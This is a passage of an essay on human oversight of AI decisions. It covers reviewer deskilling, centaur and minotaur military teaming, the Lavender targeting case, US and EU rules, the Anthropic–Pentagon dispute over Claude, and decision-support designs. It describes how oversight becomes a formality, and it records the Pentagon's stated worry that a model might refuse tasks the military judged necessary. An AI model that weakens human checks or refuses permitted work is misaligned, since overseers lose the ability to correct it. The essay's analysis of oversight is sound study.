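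The study also didn't measure the skill that matters most for overseeing this kind of AI, finding growths that the software fails to mark. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who wait for the software's marks will miss growths it doesn't detect, such as serrated polyps, which look different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues left the most common kind of serrated growth out of their detection rate. In their reply, they agree that the loss might be larger for these growths because finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

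It can also be hard to separate the skills that matter from those that don't. Bainbridge warned that automation makes the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy ones. Suppose a bank lets its program decide all the ordinary loan applications and sends the loan officer only the strange ones. To judge those, she needs to know what an ordinary application looks like, but she will no longer see any, so the bank may have taken away the practice she needs for the work she has left.

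### How a loss of skill defeats oversight

A reviewer might check the decisions of an AI that is right 90% of the time. Suppose she corrects 60% of its errors and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. By the earlier formula for team accuracy, the two together are right in 93.3% of cases, so her review is worth having.

After several years with the program, she corrects only 25% of its errors and still changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The team's accuracy falls to 89.8%, slightly below what the program achieves alone. She would have to correct at least 27% of the errors to make up for the right answers she changes.

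| Out of 10,000 decisions | At the start | Several years later |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors she corrects | 600 | 250 |
| Right answers she spoils | 270 | 270 |
| Decisions she changes | 870 | 520 |
| Accuracy of the team | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Nobody's formal role has changed. She still reads every case, has the final say and signs the result. She has kept her authority, and perhaps her time and information, but has lost the competence she needs to use them well.

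Her employer could easily misread the records. She now changes 5.2% of decisions, down from 8.7%, and a manager might conclude that the program has improved. He could test this by planting some errors and seeing how many she catches.

These rates are invented, and none of the studies above followed how many AI errors a reviewer corrected over several years. The second rate might also change. If she has simply become more willing to accept the program's answers, she will probably change fewer right answers to wrong ones. If that rate fell from 3% to 1%, the team would be right in 91.6% of cases, still better than the AI alone, but she would catch far fewer errors than her employer had paid for.

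The loss is much larger when the AI gets worse. Suppose the hospital's new scanner reduces the program's accuracy to 73%, as in the earlier example. The reviewer would raise the team's accuracy to 87.0% with her original skills, but only to 77.6% with her later correction rate. Her loss of skill lowers the team's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the program works well and by almost 9.5 when it doesn't. This is Bainbridge's problem again, since the hospital kept the reviewer largely in case the program failed.

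## What has the centaur idea meant in war?

Armed forces also keep people in automated systems partly in case the machine fails. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) describes C-RAM, an American radar-controlled rapid-fire gun that defends against incoming rockets and shells. The gun can select and destroy targets on its own, but US doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

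In November 2015, Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave a speech that made cooperation between people and machines a core part of the Pentagon's strategy for keeping its military lead. The defence analyst Paul Scharre presented this arrangement as a model of "centaur warfighting", a term he coined and linked to centaur chess. He explained the idea in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (Scharre, 2015), a note to the press on 9 November, just after the speech, and developed it in a 2016 article, *Centaur Warfighting*.

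Scharre argued that machines react faster, combine more data and strike more precisely than people, but can't depart from their instructions when something unexpected happens. People can do that and make moral judgements, so a team should fight better than either would alone, which is a claim of synergy. Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea* describes the person as overseer, fail-safe and moral compass, while the machine carries out the person's commands.

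This leaves the C-RAM operator a clear decision, to approve or reject each target. But Scharre also allowed for systems in which the operator only watches and can intervene, and he thought faster combat might make them necessary. The Pentagon used the word "centaur" even more loosely. Macak and Jensen (2017) report that its strategy treated several kinds of teaming as centaurs. According to an article in War on the Rocks, people would stay in command "at the mission level" without performing every task by hand. A commander at that level might choose the area and purpose of an attack and never see the individual targets.

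Scharre has since become less sure that people can keep up. He told 80,000 Hours that war might become too fast for humans to manage, perhaps over several decades.

### Minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke think centaur warfighting gets the likely division of labour backwards. AI is already good at many of the mental tasks of war, such as identifying targets and setting priorities, while robots are still bad at moving through mud and rubble or handling objects. Armed forces will therefore find it easier to replace the people who give orders than the people who carry and load the weapons. They think military planners have missed this because of drones, which meet few obstacles in the air and rarely have to pick anything up.

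Their civilian example is an Amazon warehouse, where software decides what to ship and tells workers what to fetch and from where. The software stores goods wherever is most efficient, so the workers couldn't find them without it. An artillery crew that hauls and loads a gun for a computer to aim would be in much the same position.

They also expect AI advice to turn into orders. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical information, and has asked suppliers for AI that detects targets and helps plan missions. A soldier who sees a warning in the headset will probably follow it, partly because of automation bias and partly because the AI may have information from drones and satellites that she lacks. Once the AI is usually right, a soldier who ignores it endangers her comrades, so her officers will have good reason to require her to follow it.

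Sparrow and Henschke therefore make a moral argument for minotaurs as well as a prediction. Commanders owe it to their troops to avoid friendly fire and needless risk, and a country fighting for a just cause has strong reasons to field the force most likely to win.

Sparrow and Henschke still find the idea disturbing. A machine that sends people to their deaths may treat them merely as means, since it can't respect them as people with purposes of their own. Its power over them may also be arbitrary, because it can't take part in the exchange of reasons that would justify its orders. Grieving parents will want to know whom to blame, and Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to assign responsibility to a person further up the chain of command.

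They admit that human generals also use soldiers as means and don't always justify their orders. But a soldier can ask a human commander for reasons, and a court can punish the commander for a criminal order. That difference seems large enough for the objection to stand, although it depends on courts punishing such commanders.

The prediction is easier to dispute than the moral worry. Sparrow and Henschke have no combat data or experiments showing that minotaurs beat centaurs. They note that AI excels at wargames, but concede that simulations don't yet represent terrain and weapons accurately enough to train an AI general. An enemy will also try to deceive the software, so people have a reason to keep checking it for errors. If robots improve quickly, armed forces may replace soldiers with them instead of putting soldiers under an AI's direction.

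Sparrow and Henschke also suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it. But an operator who rarely overrides the system isn't necessarily rubber-stamping its decisions, and may still reliably stop the gun from firing at a friendly helicopter.

Finally, they accept that the contrast is "overdrawn" and depends on who is counted as part of the team. An infantry squad could take its orders from an AI while a human officer directs that AI and elected politicians set the war's aims. People would then be in charge of the war as a whole, but the squad would have very little say in what it does that day.

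### When a person approves each strike

Decision-support systems suggest targets and leave the attack to people. They look like centaurs because a person approves each strike, but her influence depends on how many targets she gets, how long she has to review each one, and where the target list came from.

Suppose ten officers each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets. If analysts propose 20 targets a day, each can get four hours of review. If software raises the number to 800, each can get only six minutes. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* warns that such systems can shorten the process from finding a target to attacking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. But a commander could add reviewers or attack fewer targets, so the time spent reviewing each one is partly the commander's decision.

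An officer who gets a ready-made list of suspects can remove names from it, but she has no say in the criteria for including them. If the software counts anyone who often phones a known fighter as a suspect, she may see only that it rated a man highly, not why.

The best-known case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes it based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at its peak had marked as many as 37,000. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were right. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining why the program had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about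 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If one in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. A 20-second check would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but it would miss a man who shared a fighter's name or had been given a fighter's old phone. The officers described both as sources of error.

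The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database in Gaza* (2024). The army said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that attacking it would be lawful.

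The two accounts contradict each other about what the program did, but both could be true about the checks, because an army can require independent examination while officers under pressure skip it. Records of how long officers spent on each target would settle much of the disagreement, but the army hasn't published them.

Even if the officers' account is right, saying that a machine chose whom to kill would be misleading, because commanders decided to use the list, accepted its error rate, and set the rating at which a person was marked. Commanders had a great deal of control over the campaign, while the officers who approved individual targets had very little control over who was on the list.

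### The neocentaur

William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College use Lavender as a warning. In an article for the Modern War Institute, they call the process "minotaur drift", in which people under the pressure of combat give up the oversight they were supposed to exercise. Their remedy is the "neocentaur", a model for pairing people with AI in the mental work of war. The kind of AI varies with the level of command:

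- Strategic: senior leaders work with hybrid AI, which combines fixed rules with a generative model, and keep the judgements about unforeseen situations. Barry and Wilcox want no minotaurs here.
- Operational: corps and division headquarters use AI mostly for calculation. Planning teams may need to be kept away from purely generative tools that draft whole plans, because tired staff will edit a draft instead of thinking of alternatives.
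- Tactical: AI helps small-unit leaders understand the battle, while soldiers do most of the physical work that ground robots can't.

At the two lower levels, Barry and Wilcox would allow a minotaur only if a leader deliberately chose it. This rule is sensible because it makes someone answerable for handing over the decision.

They also want the software to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. In their example, a headquarters needs to know how much time and fuel an infantry brigade will need to travel from an airfield to its objective. A talented planner takes several hours to work this out, and they expect hybrid AI to take seconds. Determinism makes the software easier to test, but a deterministic program can be wrong in the same way every time, and officers may trust it more because it is consistent. Determinism wouldn't obviously have helped with Lavender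 either. As the officers described it, Lavender rated people rather than writing plans, and the trouble was how little anyone checked the ratings.

The evidence for the neocentaur is thin. Barry and Wilcox say they have tested it in the classroom and in strategic wargames, and that experienced Army wargamers have validated the related software. They don't report how many people took part, how teams without the software did, or how often anyone caught its errors. A related article, Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, also appeals to "observed hybrid performance" and its writers' experience. Barry and Wilcox cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 office workers that supports their worry but didn't test their solution. In that survey, people who used generative AI reported shifting from solving problems to checking and integrating its answers.

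### What American policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

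The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, and it doesn't ban weapons that select their own. In a 2018 paper for the international talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. People can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander might therefore comply if she releases a weapon to attack any tank it finds in a stretch of desert over the next hour, even though she doesn't know which tanks it will hit. The directive applies to weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to a person largely falls outside it.

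In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. The deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions needed updating because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

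The Pentagon did change its targeting doctrine, a separate document, in April. The new version describes a person initiating actions in current practice, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but it warns against relying too much on AI and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the statement doesn't contradict the doctrine's view of the future, but it doesn't promise that the practice will last either.

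In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the command is still a concept.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to settle part of this question by contract. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company told a federal appeals court in its petition that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 and in September asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

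Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon replied that once it has bought a technology it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers shouldn't dictate military operations. Hegseth demanded agreement by 27 February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

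Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation under one law "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

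The federal court's majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. A Pentagon spokesman said the ruling "completely validates" its position, and Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed.

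In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

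Anthropic and the Pentagon both say that people currently make the decisions to use force, but they disagree about who may change that. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon couldn't lift alone, while the Pentagon wanted the choice to stay with the government. If Anthropic's only reason for keeping a person in the decision is that models aren't reliable enough, its argument would weaken as models improve.

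The ban also would not have affected most decision support. In March, while the dispute was in court, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### International talks

A conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, since 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so new rules might not cover a system like Lavender, where an officer approves each target after 20 seconds.

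## Why require a human decision, and what does the law demand?

Civilian law also often requires a person to approve or review what a machine recommends. Suppose a welfare office has a program that decides 95% of benefit claims correctly, while its caseworkers get 88% right on their own. A caseworker must still sign every refusal, but she spends 30 seconds on each and almost never changes one.

Her review probably doesn't make the decisions more accurate, so the office needs another reason to keep it. People usually offer three: somebody must answer for the decision, the office owes the claimant reasons and a hearing, and public power needs the public's consent.

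### Answering, hearing and consent

Nobody can punish a program or get a sincere apology from it, so a person has to answer for a wrong refusal. But the caseworker is responsible for little of the error, because she didn't choose the program and can't find its mistakes in 30 seconds. The director who bought it, accepted its error rate and set her workload is far more responsible. This argument supports naming a responsible official, but it doesn't show that a person must decide every claim.

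One objection is that a director who answers for thousands of refusals may see each one as a statistic, while a caseworker who has to make up her own mind might take more care over the claimant in front of her. That is a good reason to give caseworkers real decisions and enough time to make them, but it doesn't justify having them sign off on a decision in 30 seconds.

Software can often give a claimant a reason, such as income above the limit, but a hearing needs someone who listens to her reply and can change the result. She might say that the money in her account was a loan from her sister. Even if she is wrong, the office owes her an answer about her own case, and the program's 95% average doesn't provide one.

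The caseworker who signs the refusal never hears about the sister. If the office refuses 10,000 claims a month, signing the refusals takes about 83 hours, enough time for 166 half-hour hearings. Claimants would probably get more from the hearings. But Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many don't know about the right or can't afford to use it. The office would have to explain the right to everyone it refused, and perhaps keep paying them until the hearing.

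The argument from consent is that voters give officials their powers through laws, while a program's definition of "income" can change who gets benefits without any vote. However, caseworkers are not elected either, and people also worry that officials with a lot of discretion will treat them arbitrarily. If a legislature had openly approved the program and its rules, an automated refusal might have more public consent behind it than a caseworker's own judgement. That consent is weaker if voters accepted the program only because they thought caseworkers were deciding, when the caseworkers were signing its decisions with little review.

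The 95% figure is also meaningful only if every claim has a right answer. Some decisions don't have one, such as how much hardship justifies an exception to a rule. Green cites the view that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context. A caseworker needs more than 30 seconds to judge hardship. Relying on human judgement also means that two claimants with the same facts may get different results from different caseworkers, and no formula settles how much of that inequality is acceptable.

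### Meaningful human control

If people don't decide every case, they need some other way to control the system and remain responsible for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it became popular before anyone had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions:

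- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered, it would have acted differently.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

They adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Someone with a phobia might be unable to leave his house, even though he knows he should go out and help a person in the street. He lacks this control because his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts.

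Tracking requires more than a record of correct answers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so the program would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Having a person press a button whenever a light comes on isn't enough to satisfy them.

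A crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows how the conditions apply outside war. A self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) reports that the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo, and Volvo's safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they didn't work while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Video showed her glancing down just before the crash.

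The car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved presumably wanted it to stop for people wherever they crossed, and it didn't.

Tracing depends on what the people involved knew. The engineers may have understood the software's limits but relied on the driver to make up for them. The driver may have known she was responsible for preventing a crash but overestimated the software, or her own ability to watch it for hours. If so, nobody had both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, and the car was outside meaningful human control even though a person was at the wheel.

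Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest looking for remedies beyond the software. A city could give automated cars separate lanes to keep them apart from cyclists. Companies could also study whether drivers are able and motivated to supervise the car, instead of just assigning them the duty.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account helps find gaps in responsibility, but a system can meet both of its conditions while the wrong people are in charge. A credit score could track a lender's wish for profit, and a manager could understand the score and accept responsibility for it, but the loan officer and the applicant would still have no influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, and they say that whose reasons it should track, and how closely, depends on the context.

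### The moral crumple zone

Soon after the Arizona crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that she wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

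Her most detailed aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots without the usual protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to cause the problem. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

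French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the pilots' training. Airbus had started replacing that type of sensor because of icing, but not yet on this plane. American news reports mostly blamed the pilots for losing control.

Elish thinks aviation rules make this outcome likely. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. Under the certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

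The pilots did have some control over the plane. They were above 30,000 feet when the trouble started, and a simple manoeuvre could have saved them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but very poor epistemic access. Elish claims only that they took more of the blame than their share of control justified, not that they made no mistakes.

Elish also doesn't claim that this always happens. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the machine did what its designers intended. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, but investigators had been working on the case for months before it became public, and the blame fell on the manufacturer's software. A few chosen cases can't show how common crumple zones are.

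The welfare caseworker could easily become one. Her name is on every refusal, and she is the last person who can stop a wrong one. If a newspaper found a family that had lost its benefits by mistake, the director could truthfully say that a trained member of staff had approved the decision.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green argues that laws often create this arrangement while trying to protect people from it. He examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

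All of them assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green thinks most of the evidence contradicts this. In one trial he cites, London police judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges did often override risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whose scores supported release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output didn't reliably help people judge that output.

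Green also thinks these policies make bad systems easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless, and one that does change sentences has to be good enough to do so. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough.

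Human oversight also lets managers take credit for a system and pass the blame for its failures to its operators. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the software companies blamed the operators too. Yet the chief's department had chosen to use the system, which he had said was wrong 96% of the time.

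Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human review improves the decision. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. The welfare office, for example, might plant errors among the refusals and count how many its caseworkers caught. If they caught almost none, the office couldn't present their signatures as a safeguard.

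People do sometimes catch errors. Green mentions the Allegheny County hotline, where staff overrode many wrong scores, and he calls it an open question how much a better design could help. His evidence shows that oversight is unreliable, which is enough to reject laws that assume it works, but not to conclude that it never does.

His account of harmful overrides also depends partly on what the official is trying to achieve. A risk score covers only some of what a judge must weigh, so a judge who departs from it may be pursuing another legitimate goal. That can't excuse treating Black defendants more harshly at the same score, but an override can lower predictive accuracy without being a mistake.

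Another reply is that claimants deserve a hearing even if hearings don't reduce errors. Green's evidence is about quality control, so it doesn't count against this. He could answer that a legislature that wants claimants to be heard should write a law that requires hearings, instead of promising that a caseworker will catch the program's mistakes.

Institutional oversight could become a formality too. Agencies would write their own justifications, few members of the public would have the time or knowledge to check them, and a majority might approve a program that mainly harms an unpopular minority. Even so, one careful review before a program starts is more realistic than expecting reviewers to judge thousands of cases carefully in 30 seconds each. An agency could also get approval for the program and then give hearings to people who contest a result.

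### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats many systems that affect people's rights as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or whether to dismiss a worker. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

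- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

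This requires much more than a signature. It covers information, competence and authority, three of the four things a reviewer needs. It doesn't explicitly mention the fourth, time, although "support" and "effectively" might cover it. A welfare office could buy a well-designed program, train its caseworkers, and still give them only 30 seconds per claim.

The provision on automation bias is weak because it calls only for awareness. The doctors in Pakistan who followed planted errors had just taken a course on evaluating AI output critically. The article doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. It also doesn't require a person to make each decision, so a system can act by itself as long as somebody can oversee it.

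These rules are still untested because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, European claimants and borrowers have to rely mainly on data protection law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

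The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

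Read literally, the word "solely" might let an organisation avoid the restriction by adding any nominal human step, as Green points out. European regulators tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator said that a decision a person merely rubber-stamps still counts as automated.

The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, a year after Green's article, went further by treating a score as a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The court looked at what determined the outcome rather than who formally issued the decision. A lender that wants to keep a score outside Article 22 now has a reason to let its officers weigh other evidence, which gives them real influence, at least if the lender does it honestly.

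But a lender can also rely on one of the exceptions and leave refused applicants to ask for a human review. That can be slow. In OQ's case, more than seven years passed between her complaint and the ruling that SCHUFA owed her an explanation.

Lenders could also try to fake human influence. Some guidance suggests that a person who agrees with the machine too often isn't really deciding, so a bank might tell its officers to override a certain share of scores. If a program gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right and officers reverse 5% of them at random, accuracy falls to 86%. The records would show regular disagreement even though the overrides left applicants worse off.

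### California's law on dismissals

California's SB 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026), it would be the first such law in the United States. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected because it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

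The new law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employee must get a written notice that discloses this reliance and names a contact, and can ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

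The reviewer can stop a dismissal, because the employer can't use the system's output if she concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The law is much weaker on what the reviewer has to do. A California Legislature analysis from April describes a version of the bill that required an "independent investigation" whenever a system assisted in the decision. By June, according to another Legislature analysis, the bill required the investigation only when the employer relied primarily on the system. The final law requires no investigation, and the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it.

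For example, a warehouse program might recommend dismissing a packer because she scans too few items. Her manager opens the scanning log, sees the low numbers and confirms the recommendation. He has complied, but because he didn't have to speak to her, he hasn't learned that her scanner was faulty. An employer could meet the requirement with only a signature and a copy of the log.

The law doesn't require the reviewer to have any training or a minimum amount of time, and it doesn't define "primarily". CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to use a trained reviewer anyway and to document each review. The law gives employees no right to a hearing before they lose their jobs. Its main duties no longer mention "deactivation", the usual term for an app cutting off a driver or courier, so they probably leave out many of the workers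 whom software manages most closely.

The legislature also removed a clause that would have let workers sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law instead. They can seek court orders and punitive damages, but the standard penalty is $500 per violation, which could easily be less than the cost of a proper investigation.

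## Which designs keep people in the key decisions?

A manager who confirms a dismissal by checking only the scanning log the program used adds nothing to the decision. If the process had required him to talk to the packer and write down his own view before seeing the recommendation, he would probably have learned about her faulty scanner. Designers have proposed several changes of this kind.

| Design | What the person does | What the AI does | Failure it addresses |
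|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before advice | Commits to an answer, then may revise it | Gives its answer second | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| Cognitive forcing | Has to wait, ask for the advice or answer a question before accepting | Recommends, with an obstacle in the way | Accepting without thinking |
| Critic-style AI | Makes a proposal and defends it | Asks questions or gives evidence for and against | An AI that frames the choice |
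| Fixed division | Does the parts assigned to her | Does the other parts | People redoing what the AI does better |
| Deferral | Decides the uncertain cases | Decides the rest | Attention spread over too many cases |

### Judgment before advice

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's seems to help mostly when the AI is wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Those who made their own choice first copied fewer misleading recommendations. Those who saw a misleading recommendation first did worse than a group without AI.

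*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports a similar result for legal verdicts, which were closer to the testimony when people gave them before seeing wrong AI support. But this compares verdicts made without the AI's influence to verdicts made with it, so it doesn't show whether people keep a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* included a condition in which people judged a pair of faces first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Seeing the disagreement gained them about six right answers in every 100 cases where the AI was right, and lost them about 12 in every 100 where it was wrong. On these figures, the procedure improves on people's first answers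 only if the AI is right more than about two-thirds of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who got the AI's advice in the ordinary way.

Judging first can also make people use the AI more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles. People without AI averaged 33%, people who could consult ChatGPT immediately averaged 49%, and people who could try each puzzle before consulting it averaged 67%, up from 38% on their first attempts. Those who could try first also used about twice as many of the prepared ChatGPT prompts as those with immediate access. ChatGPT's answers were always right, so the experiment doesn't show whether trying first protects people from bad advice.

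The main drawback of judging first is that it takes longer, because the person has to work out every case herself. Professionals may also dislike it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who made a provisional assessment first followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it less useful. Everett and colleagues also found with doctors that judging first doesn't necessarily give better results when the AI is usually right.

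The AI also shouldn't see the clinician's answer before it produces its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that a clinician's input can steer an AI toward either kind of recommendation. If she has made a mistake, the AI may repeat it to her as a second opinion.

### Cognitive forcing

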